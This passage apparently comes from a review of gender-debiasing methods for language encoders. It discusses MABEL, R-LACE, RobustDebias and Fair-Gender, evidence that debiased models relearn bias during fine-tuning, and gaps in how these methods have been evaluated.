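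Webster and colleagues caution that this dataset contains labelling errors, and that a model may need to recognize gender to treat differently worded biographies equally well. In the MABEL paper, He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can substantially reshape the encoder, and cite a 2022 study by Kaneko and colleagues in which debiased models relearned biases. They propose combining MABEL with a method that also acts during fine-tuning. One such method, R-LACE, had a typical gap of 11.5 points at similar accuracy, but it requires gender labels for each person in the training data.

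Neither RobustDebias nor Fair-Gender has been put through this kind of test. Gandhi and colleagues evaluated RobustDebias only on StereoSet, SEAT and CrowS-Pairs, and Yu and colleagues used GLUE to check Fair-Gender's accuracy, not its bias. RobustDebias would be easier to test because each of its models already has a counterpart trained on the same sentences with an ordinary loss. Fine-tuning both on biographies, with several seeds, would show whether the change of loss affects how the model classifies people.
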